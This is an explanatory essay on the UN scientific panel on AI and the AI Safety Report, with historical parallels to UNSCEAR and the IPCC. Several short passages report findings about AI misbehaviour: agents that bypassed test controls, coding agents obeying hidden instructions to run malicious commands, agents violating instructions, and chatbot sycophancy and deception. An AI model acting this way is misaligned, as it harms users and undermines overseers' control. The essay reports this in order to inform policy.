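In July 2024, before the first full report was finished, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, held a workshop on who should produce these assessments in the long run. The UK's original one-year mandate was running out, and UN members were still negotiating over a panel of their own. In the paper that followed, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports, because they thought no single report could meet all the demands on it. Governments are more likely to accept a report if many of them take part and it covers what each cares about, but that makes it slower and less focused. Limiting a report to peer-reviewed research makes it more rigorous but leaves out the newest information.

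Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports. The UN would produce one every few years, covering the benefits of AI as well as its risks, with governments and scientists working on it together as they do in the IPCC. It would be slow and open to political pressure, but governments would be more likely to accept the results, and the officials involved would get to know each other. The other report would continue Bengio's work. Independent academics would write it at least once a year and control the text, while governments might do no more than endorse the list of questions. Pouget and colleagues thought this independence would be especially useful for forecasts, which governments might otherwise fight over. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report includes forecasts and scenarios, based partly on work by the OECD.

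They advised against letting the UN run both reports, because it had no secretariat with the technical knowledge of the UK's institute and because political disputes over one report could spread to the other. But if only one report was possible, they thought a UN report was probably the most workable. They rated three possible hosts for the independent report against four criteria. "Robust" here means able to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

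| Candidate | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes had technical staff and contacts in the companies, but in 2024 only ten countries and the European Union had committed to setting one up, and China was not among them. The OECD had long experience of yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich and aligned with the West, and it needs their consensus to make decisions. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, had the widest membership, but it usually raises money project by project and might have had less success than a government body in getting companies to cooperate.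 No candidate was strong on both competence and inclusiveness, which may help to explain why Britain still runs the report.

Pouget and colleagues wanted the two reports to be loosely linked. The UN could sign an agreement to request the independent report each year and use it as evidence, and the two could share advisers or staff. Work on one should not hold up the other. They pointed out that an outside report can influence the UN without any formal link, as did the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006.

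The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) later suggested how governments might control the UN's text without the IPCC's need for consensus. An advisory council could amend the report if two-thirds of its members agreed to each change. It would aim to approve the final version by consensus, but two-thirds would be enough. A single government could not force a deletion, though a large group of them still could.

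The UN Panel, by contrast, is made up of experts instead of governments, and it reports every year instead of every few years. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a UN process led only by scientists, which they feared might dilute the treatment of risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The Panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue. It covers seven areas, including agriculture, the economy, human rights and child safety as well as security, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). But Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, also warned in the Panel's press release that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

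Governments therefore have two reports, which divide the subject matter roughly as Pouget and colleagues proposed. But independent experts lead both, and the same scientist chairs one and co-chairs the other.

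## How the UN scientific panel on AI works

The UN Panel's 40 experts decide what goes into their report, and governments cannot approve or amend it as they do IPCC reports. But governments wrote the Panel's mandate and appointed its members, and they could end its work as early as 2027.

### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly created the Panel and the Global Dialogue together in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025.

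The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals and do not represent a government or an employer. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and issue one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They may also issue thematic briefs on subjects they choose. In September 2026 they warned about AI agents that had bypassed controls in a security test, according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

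The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year, but the resolution does not oblige them to act on those views.

The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints. He must look for expertise in AI and related fields, balance regions and sexes, include candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and consider government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

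The preamble limits the Panel to the non-military domain, so the Panel's first report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

The resolution gives the Panel no budget. The UN has to support it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The resolution's last paragraph allows the General Assembly to decide whether to continue the Panel when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The members' terms run until February 2029, according to Minkara on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly could therefore close the Panel before their terms end.

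### What governments changed in the drafts

Governments negotiated the text through several drafts, which the UN published during the talks. The table compares revisions 2, 3 and 4 with the adopted resolution.

| Subject | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
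| Governments' nominations | Considered | Considered | Not mentioned | Considered |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| UN employees | Not excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Updates to the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Donations | No duty to publish | Public | Public | Public |
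| Later agreement on AI governance | Chapter in the 2027 review | General Assembly resolution | Negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Most of the safeguards appeared in revision 3 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, in June 2025. Revision 2 had only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, though it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. Governments then made disclosure compulsory but deleted those adjectives, which gives candidates slightly more room to decide what counts as a conflict.

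Revision 3 excluded military AI from the resolution itself, which might have left the Panel free to study it. Revision 4, in July, extended the exclusion to the Panel's activities.

Governments agreed to stricter rules for the experts but became more cautious about what should follow from the Panel's work. In June they were considering a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, and in July a declaration that companies and other groups could also endorse. The final text provides only for the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings".

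### The dispute over a link to governments

The main dispute was over whether governments should have any say in running the Panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence.

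This is one side's account, but the drafts are consistent with it. Revision 4 dropped governments' nominations, and the final text restored them, along with the limit on members of one nationality. Developing countries therefore seem to have won a concession on nominations, but they did not get the link. The resolution also contains nothing like the advisory council of governments that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested during the negotiations.

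Both sides had a reasonable case. Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings useless to policymakers. The IPCC's summaries have the advantage that governments have agreed to them. The UN Panel's reports lack that agreement, but the Panel can publish every year without waiting for it.

The two sides agreed more easily on limiting the influence of technology companies and the UN itself over the Panel. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for donations and for responsibility over AI, and some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. Governments wanted the UN to provide logistics but no advice on substance. They did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so they asked for support from across the UN system, including its Inter-Agency Working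 Group on AI. That office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, as the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel confirms.

Oweke reports that governments also failed to agree on detailed working rules and settled for a vague resolution. In the IPCC and IPBES, all member governments jointly decide how authors prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves and then apply them.

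### Members and working methods

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted to appoint the 40 people on the Secretary-General's list. They are 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the resolution allows, and eight members come from Africa. The membership is therefore much more geographically diverse than the AI industry, which American and Chinese companies dominate.

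The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. They had about three months to write their first report. In the report's closing pages, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It mentions no outside review of the draft and leaves wider consultation with experts until after publication. An IPCC draft, by comparison, goes through two rounds of outside review.

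Three staff members of the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the Panel on content, which was meant to protect its independence. The Panel gives no similar assurance about its nine rapporteurs, who came from UN bodies such as the ITU and UNESCO, although governments had worried about such bodies influencing its work.

The Panel has to document disagreement as well as consensus, but it has not explained how its members settle their own disputes. A disclaimer in the report describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It also calls the members' agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The report records no member's dissent and does not use a fixed scale of confidence like the IPCC's. The AI Safety Report, by contrast, included objections from Ireland's nominee at the back.

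The report is better at showing where researchers disagree. It cites a study that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, along with Danish data showing almost no effect. It also lists questions that the evidence cannot yet answer with confidence, including how AI affects productivity across the economy and whether rules for AI work. Governments cannot learn from the report whether the panel's 40 members disagree with one another.

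### The preliminary report

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report groups its findings into seven domains, and the table gives an example from each.

| Domain | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | Purpose-built tools bring measurable gains, but only with suitable infrastructure and trained people |
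| Economy | Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten |
| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions made widely used coding agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims generated by AI can persuade people as well as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | Developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of more than 7,000 languages |
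| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, but they rarely measure real-world effectiveness |

The Panel's main warning is that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to about 95%. The Panel found no reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under control, and it found growing evidence that AI agents sometimes violate their instructions.

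The Panel gives as much attention to who controls the technology. In 2025, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models, and 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States. 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The Panel warns that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI without any practical control over its safeguards or how well it suits local needs.

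In several of the examples, the benefits depend on how people use the technology. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and thousands kept their sight because a care network already existed to treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved mathematics practice results by 48%, but the students who relied on it did worse on a later test. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127% and reduced the later harm.

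The UN Panel and the AI Safety Report agree on much, but they are not independent sources. Bengio leads both, and the Panel repeatedly cites the 2026 AI Safety Report, including for its central idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too late if they wait for good evidence and may choose badly if they act early. A minister who finds the same conclusion in both should not treat one as independent confirmation of the other.

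The report also shows signs of its short schedule. The executive summary starts a comparison of American jobs in 1945, while the chapter on the economy starts it in 1940. The report also states that AI-generated deepfakes have heavily influenced elections. According to The Sociable's *AI erodes information integrity, weakens shared reality required for public trust*, the source cited for this is a Brennan Center for Justice article that found no direct, measurable effect on any election result. The report's case study on elections is more careful and acknowledges that experts disagree. An outside reviewer would probably have caught both problems.

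The Panel sometimes goes beyond describing options. It calls a change from regulating content to regulating the design of AI systems "the most urgent governance shift required", which is hard to reconcile with its non-prescriptive mandate. It also suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries, and that a UN platform is a promising place for companies, governments and scientists to talk. These statements are milder, but they favour the UN, which houses the Panel. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* questions whether the Panel's subject is purely scientific, and argues that the UN's plans for spreading AI rely on private investment that could entrench large companies' dominance.

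### The Global Dialogue

The Panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups meet at the Dialogue for up to two days a year to compare their approaches to AI. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safety, human rights, open-source software and the shortage of skills and computing power in developing countries. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and draft a summary of the discussion.

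Delegates had five days to read the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* before the meeting opened. The UN had announced it as the Panel's first annual report, but Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "down payment" at the launch, according to a United Nations transcript. The next annual report is due at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page. It will be the first to follow a full year's work and will appear shortly before governments review the Panel's future.

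The Dialogue may also restore some of the government influence that richer countries resisted. In its plans for the coming year, the Panel promises to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution gives governments no power to set such tasks. If the Panel accepts them, governments could shape its agenda, though not its conclusions.

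### Is the Panel independent?

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the public could not check the Panel's independence. They objected that the UN asked people to trust the scientists without publishing the information that would justify that trust, but they did not claim that anyone had captured the Panel. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had served on the UN AI Advisory Body that proposed the Panel.

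The Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind support, and says it could not have done its work without them. It does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. The resolution requires only that contributions be public, so naming the donors may satisfy it. But without the amounts, readers can't tell whether a donor covered a small part of the budget or most of it.

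The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay co-founder Pierre Omidyar. It disclosed an investment in the AI company Anthropic in April 2024, according to *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar Raises Conflict Of Interest*, an article by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. The investment creates a potential conflict of interest because the Panel assesses Anthropic's products, and its longest case study on cybersecurity describes the company's Mythos model, partly from Anthropic's own publications. This potential conflict is not evidence that the donation affected the text. Such funding is also common in the field. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, disclosed beneath it that it had received Omidyar grants too.

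In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Some members have more direct ties to the industry. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The resolution's limits on nationality and affiliation do not prevent this. The nationality limit applies to members' citizenship, and since the Panel has only two American members, at least two of these four must be citizens of other countries. The affiliation limit allows two people from each company.

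Company researchers know things about advanced AI that outsiders do not, which is a good reason to consult them. The AI Safety Report has used them only as reviewers, but on the UN Panel they are co-authors. They make up four of the Panel's 40 members, too few to outvote the rest. Their influence would depend on how the Panel makes decisions, which it has not disclosed.

A member may also have ties to a state. Ukraine abstained from the General Assembly's vote on the appointments because of the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, an account from the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Ukraine is at war with Russia and hardly a neutral judge, but a published declaration of interests would have let other governments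 check the claim.

Tucker and colleagues also suspect that prominent members' research interests explain the report's focus on the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk. This is less convincing, because the report has long passages on neglected languages, children's rights, surveillance and inequality between countries, and only two of its eight main cross-cutting findings are mostly about the capabilities and control of advanced systems. Still, the Panel has not explained how it chose its topics.

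The UN's usual response to these concerns is that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. Members also have the legal status of "experts on mission", which required each of them to promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

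This responds well to the charge that someone gives the experts orders, but poorly to the charge that they have hidden interests, because a member can follow every rule and still own shares in a company that the Panel assesses. The UN collects the information that would settle whether members have such interests, but the report includes none of it.

The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN Panel could therefore match the IPCC's practice without publishing declarations if it had such a committee, but neither the resolution nor the preliminary report mentions one.

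Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish the declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict. They also want donors to pay into a common fund, so that no government's money supports a particular report, and they want the scientists to be clearly separate from the UN office that runs the secretariat. In their view, these steps all depend on the UN secretariat and the member states, whose resolution left the Panel reliant on donations. The Panel could act alone on their other proposals, such as explaining how it reaches its conclusions and showing where its members disagree.

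### What counts as AI

A different objection is to the Panel's definition of AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares it with earlier official definitions and finds that references to the people who build AI have gradually disappeared.

In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and that people designed to work with some autonomy. In 2023 it removed both references to human choices, "human-defined" and "designed". The European Union's AI Act restored "designed" in 2024. The UN Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from "experience represented by data", and does not mention design or objectives.

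Salvaggio, who studies AI at the University of Cambridge, argues that the Panel describes AI as if it were a "system from nowhere". His example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed" it. Salvaggio replies that companies strengthened the tendency by training their models on human ratings, and that executives then released the products because their business depends on keeping users engaged. A government that follows the Panel's wording might try to correct the chatbot's behaviour, whereas Salvaggio's account might lead it to regulate how companies train chatbots.

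This criticism applies less to the rest of the report than to the definition. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". It also notes that private companies decide which data and safeguards to use and when to release a model. Salvaggio goes too far when he treats a model's deception simply as something that developers prompted. Developers choose how to train a system, but they do not choose everything it then does, and the Panel's warning about agents that violate their instructions concerns behavior that developers did not choose.

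However, legislators are more likely to copy a definition than the chapters that qualify it. The EU based the definition in its AI Act on the OECD's, and Salvaggio expects countries without their own AI researchers to rely on the Panel's.

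## Why most governments accept a shared assessment

In February 2026, 117 governments voted to appoint the UN Panel's members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 members of the General Assembly cast no vote, so acceptance ranges from active support to not objecting. Governments accept an assessment partly because they lose little by doing so. Many also expect to benefit, though not always in the ways their delegates mention in public.

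### What governments keep

An assessment creates no obligations. The resolution that set up the UN Panel is not a treaty, so a government could support it without asking its parliament to ratify anything or change a law. Even countries that guard their independence closely had little to fear. In August 2025, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China (G77), the developing countries' negotiating bloc. He stressed sovereignty and still urged every delegation to support the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, suggests that a government could treat the accompanying Global Dialogue as a diplomatic gesture that required little of it, and notes that only the United States declined to.

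An assessment of published research also does not give foreigners access to laboratories. States are much more reluctant to admit inspectors. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union served on a UN committee that assessed the effects of radiation, using data that governments chose to supply. During the same years, they could not agree on how many inspections each would allow on its territory to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests.

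A government can also ignore what an assessment finds. The radiation committee, which had a Soviet member, reported in 1958 on the harm that nuclear tests could do. Three years later the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere, and the United States soon followed. Both governments had to answer to public opinion, but the committee could not penalise them.

Finally, governments keep some control over each assessment. They approve the summary of each IPCC assessment and appoint the experts on the UN Panel. CSIS observes that many governments used the debates on the Panel to insist on states' right to shape it.

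India made such a demand in 1955, when it objected to a draft under which each country would send a single scientist to the radiation committee (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 780th Meeting*). That scientist would have had to choose his own colleagues, and India thought governments should choose their representatives themselves.

### What governments hope to gain

Small and poor countries gain expertise that they could not afford on their own. In August 2025, Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said that the Panel and the Dialogue would build knowledge among the UN's members and that developing countries would benefit most. Iran's delegate asked in February that developing countries be able to benefit from impartial scientific guidance.

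But developing countries asked for more than an assessment can supply. In August, the G77 called for "robust capacity-building", which usually means help training people and building infrastructure. The Panel can describe a shortage of computing power or engineers, but it cannot pay for a data centre or train anyone. The bloc's support for the Panel therefore looks partly like a way to get those demands onto the UN's agenda.

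Governments that take part also gain some influence over how others understand the problem. CSIS thinks developing countries wanted to help write the norms for AI instead of having richer countries set them. China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

This is close to what the G77 wanted, but CSIS believes that China also hopes to weaken American leadership in AI and win goodwill while the United States withdraws from such talks. China's statements lend some support to that reading. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu argued for international consensus and criticized "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls. But CSIS notes that China took the same line at Bletchley in 2023, when Washington still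 supported international efforts on AI, so China cannot simply be exploiting the American withdrawal.

Western governments talked mostly about independence. In February, Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, said the Panel's legitimacy would depend on its scientific excellence and independence. Britain's delegate urged the 40 experts to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

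CSIS adds reputation as a less high-minded motive. A Western government that supports the Panel appears open to the rest of the world while committing little. Insisting on independence also makes it harder for rivals such as China and Russia to steer the experts. Britain's request is easier to accept as sincere, because published rules would limit its own influence as much as anyone's.

Some governments may accept an assessment because agreeing to study a problem postpones acting on it. No delegate gave this as a reason for supporting the UN Panel, and none was likely to, so their public statements cannot show whether it was one. Older records reveal more about this motive, and those of the radiation committee and the IPCC also help show how much influence governments gained by taking part.

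### The radiation committee and the nuclear test ban

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion scattered radioactive material, called fallout, that contaminated hundreds of people, including the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. The test set off a worldwide argument about fallout and whether to stop nuclear testing.

Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, a history of that argument, describes how a movement of scientists proposed a UN study of fallout to help regulate nuclear tests internationally. The United States and Britain agreed to sponsor a UN committee but wanted it to be purely technical, to keep the question of fallout separate from that of a test ban.

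Others kept linking the study of radiation to atomic tests. In July 1955, when the British government announced its support for the American proposal, the MP Arthur Henderson asked whether the inquiry would be more effective if the tests stopped (Hansard 1955). In September, India asked the UN for an organisation that would collect data on radiation, including the effects of test explosions. Lall (1955) made India's case in *Dissemination of Information on the Effects of Atomic Radiation*, arguing that all nations might suffer from the tests, not only those that conducted them.

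The UN General Assembly debated the proposals that November. The Soviet Union wanted the Assembly to respond to public demands for an end to nuclear explosions. Britain replied that military questions were out of place and opposed every amendment that raised them. It also opposed an Indian proposal that the committee jointly evaluate the reports it received, arguing that even geneticists in a single country found it hard to agree.

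The draft resolution gave the committee 11 members. Twenty Latin American countries objected that four seats would go to "Anglo-Saxon" countries and only one to Latin America. They asked to add Argentina, Mexico, Belgium and Egypt, while Britain and the United States argued for keeping the committee small.

In December 1955 the Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) with experts from 15 nations (Herran, 2013, *From unscare to UNSCEAR*). All four additional countries got seats. The United States and Britain had lost the argument over membership but had kept a test ban out of the committee's mandate.

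UNSCEAR still exists and now has scientists from 31 countries. Governments supply it with data, ask for reports and review drafts, but do not approve the text. It reports directly to the General Assembly, which passes resolutions acknowledging its work. Pouget and colleagues think this arrangement works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and because the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology. They doubt it would suit AI, where the science changes quickly and governments have large economic and security interests.

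The committee held its first session in March 1956 and issued its first two substantive reports in 1958 and 1962, according to the IAEA's *UNSCEAR*. The United States and Britain had the best research resources, and Higuchi describes how they used them to guide the committee towards a reassuring conclusion and how Japanese and Soviet scientists gradually reduced their influence.

The two sponsors gained influence by taking part, but so did the countries that disagreed with them. Japan, for example, did not belong to the UN when the Assembly set up the committee. Researchers had found highly contaminated rice there, and a draft of the 1958 report warned that people who ate rice might receive five times the bone marrow dose of people who drank milk.

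By May 1958, Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, expected the report to make testing harder to defend. He explained why in a secret message to Washington, the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*. Few of the report's facts were new, and many came from the US National Academy of Sciences, but he thought the UN's name would bring them worldwide attention.

The draft estimated that the danger from tests was only a fraction of that from medical and natural radiation, but that continued testing could cause 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year on the most pessimistic assumptions. It also concluded that people's health would benefit if nuclear explosions stopped contaminating the environment. Lodge expected many readers to treat this as a call to suspend tests. He advised Washington to announce a suspension before the report came out if it was already moving towards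 one.

Earlier that month, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1259 From USUN*, Lodge had urged officials to stop dismissing fallout as negligible and to fully support the committee's findings. The American government was free to ignore the committee, but Lodge, its ambassador, thought the United States was losing the respect of informed people and letting the Soviet Union portray it as an apologist for fallout.

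The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons late in 1958. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. Higuchi concludes that the new understanding of fallout influenced the decisions that led to the pause. In August 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

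UNSCEAR's reports were one of several causes of the treaty. During the pause, scientists and residents in places such as Minnesota and Wales tested local food and drink for radioactivity. Such surveys found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit how little science supported their assurances. Weapons scientists also learned to test underground, so governments could give up atmospheric tests without giving up new weapons. The treaty left underground tests legal, so it dealt with the fallout that UNSCEAR had assessed but did much less to slow the arms race.

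The committee did not delay an imminent ban on hydrogen bomb tests, since President Eisenhower had said in February 1955 that he saw nothing to gain from one outside a wider disarmament agreement. But while the scientists worked, the United States and Britain could answer demands for a ban by pointing to the inquiry, and they went on testing for almost three years. The inquiry, which they had sponsored, then strengthened the case against testing.

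### Why American officials wanted an intergovernmental climate panel

The IPCC began as a compromise within the US government. At a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, an international group of scientists concluded that the first half of the 21st century would bring greater warming than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), had just helped negotiate a convention on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging the United States to act (Agrawala, 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*).

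In July 1986 UNEP and the conference's other two sponsors set up a group of six experts to advise on greenhouse gases. The group had no budget of its own and did not have to report to governments. One observer compared its members to private consultants working for the heads of the three organisations.

Tolba's letter divided the American agencies that discussed it. The Department of Energy argued against using the Villach report to justify a treaty, because government officials had not prepared the report. Agrawala suspects the department also resented a rival, since it had its own climate assessment and had to compete for many of the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and the likely policies expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty, but first wanted governments to take part in an assessment that would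 settle the disputed scientific questions.

US officials who disagreed about whether to act on climate change could agree to study it, because an intergovernmental assessment offered each of them something. The Department of Energy would get official experts, and the White House would gain time. The two agencies that were open to a treaty would get more countries involved, which would make a treaty more likely.

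American officials also wanted to prevent Tolba from controlling the climate issue as he had controlled the ozone talks, where he had alienated several U.S. allies in Latin America. They proposed that UNEP share the new body with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The WMO's executive council asked for an "intergovernmental mechanism" in 1987, and the IPCC first met in November 1988. Agrawala shows that the main decision came a year before the hot summer of 1988 and that June's large climate conference in Toronto, the events to which people often trace the panel.

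Other governments agreed partly because the United States had so much influence in both organisations. They also had reason to take part because any serious response to climate change would affect how they produced energy and used land. In *Origin and Design*, De Pryck and Hulme (2022) recount a conversation from the mid-1980s in which Bert Bolin, later the IPCC's first chair, explained the need for wider participation to a sceptical colleague. He said that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part.

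The United States gained considerable influence over the early IPCC. A State Department official, Fred Bernthal, chaired the working group on responses to climate change, which also considered what a treaty might contain. De Pryck and Hulme cite research that found the United States used this position to present its domestic efforts as effective and further action as not urgent. They think the United States probably proposed an intergovernmental body partly because it wanted control.

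But the same working group was the only forum where governments could hold preliminary talks about a treaty. Formal negotiations followed, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Jean Ripert, who chaired those negotiations, told Agrawala that because the IPCC was intergovernmental, many officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. The process had helped Ripert, so he had reason to think well of it, but the two agencies that were open to a treaty had hoped for much the same result.

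Seven years passed between Villach and the climate convention, and the IPCC probably caused only some of the delay. Agrawala argues that the science of climate change in 1985 was at least as strong as the science behind that year's ozone convention. The ozone convention, however, had a coalition of influential governments behind it before negotiations began, which a climate treaty lacked. The experts at Villach came mostly from developed countries and spoke only for themselves. Without the IPCC, governments might have signed a treaty sooner, but they might also have kept disputing who had the right to say what the science showed.

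The White House, like the sponsors of UNSCEAR, supported an assessment that gave it a few years' delay but later helped its opponents. A government that supports the UN Panel to postpone decisions on AI would take the same risk.

### Two states compared

In a hypothetical example, State A is home to several companies that build the most capable AI models. State B has none, and its hospitals, banks and ministries buy access to State A's models. Other governments ask both states to accept four arrangements.

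The four measures are a scientific assessment, the reporting of serious AI failures to an international organisation, inspection by foreign experts, and licensing. Under licensing, companies would need an international body's permission to release a powerful model. The table shows what each state would give up.

| Arrangement | State A, with frontier companies | State B, with none |
|---|---|---|
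| Assessment | Some standing, if the findings reflect badly on its companies | Almost nothing |
| Incident reporting | Information about its companies' failures, which rivals or attackers might use | Information about failures in its own hospitals, banks and ministries |
| Inspection | Control over who sees its companies' models and security measures | Little, unless it hosts large data centres |
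| Licensing | The final say on when its companies may release a model | Some choice of models, and some freedom to build its own industry later |

Of the four measures, assessment places the smallest burden on both states. Inspection and licensing would burden State A far more, because inspection could expose its most valuable commercial secrets and licensing would give outsiders a veto over one of its main industries. The burden on State B would increase much less. Incident reporting might embarrass it, for example if a public hospital had relied on a faulty system, but it has little for inspectors to examine. Licensing would mostly restrain foreign companies, although State B might have to wait longer for new models.

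The assessment is also more useful to State B than to State A. A's government can ask its companies what their models can do, and may test those models before release, so much of an assessment will be familiar to it. B's government knows mainly what the sellers tell it. If its technology ministry has five AI specialists, they could not repeat the work behind the AI Safety Report. But they could read the UN Panel's finding about coding agents that obey hidden instructions and, before signing a contract, ask the supplier what it had done about the problem.

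State B would benefit less if the assessment included little about B's languages, laws and industries, which may happen when most of the research comes from a few rich countries. B therefore has a practical reason to want its own experts involved, besides the prestige of a seat.

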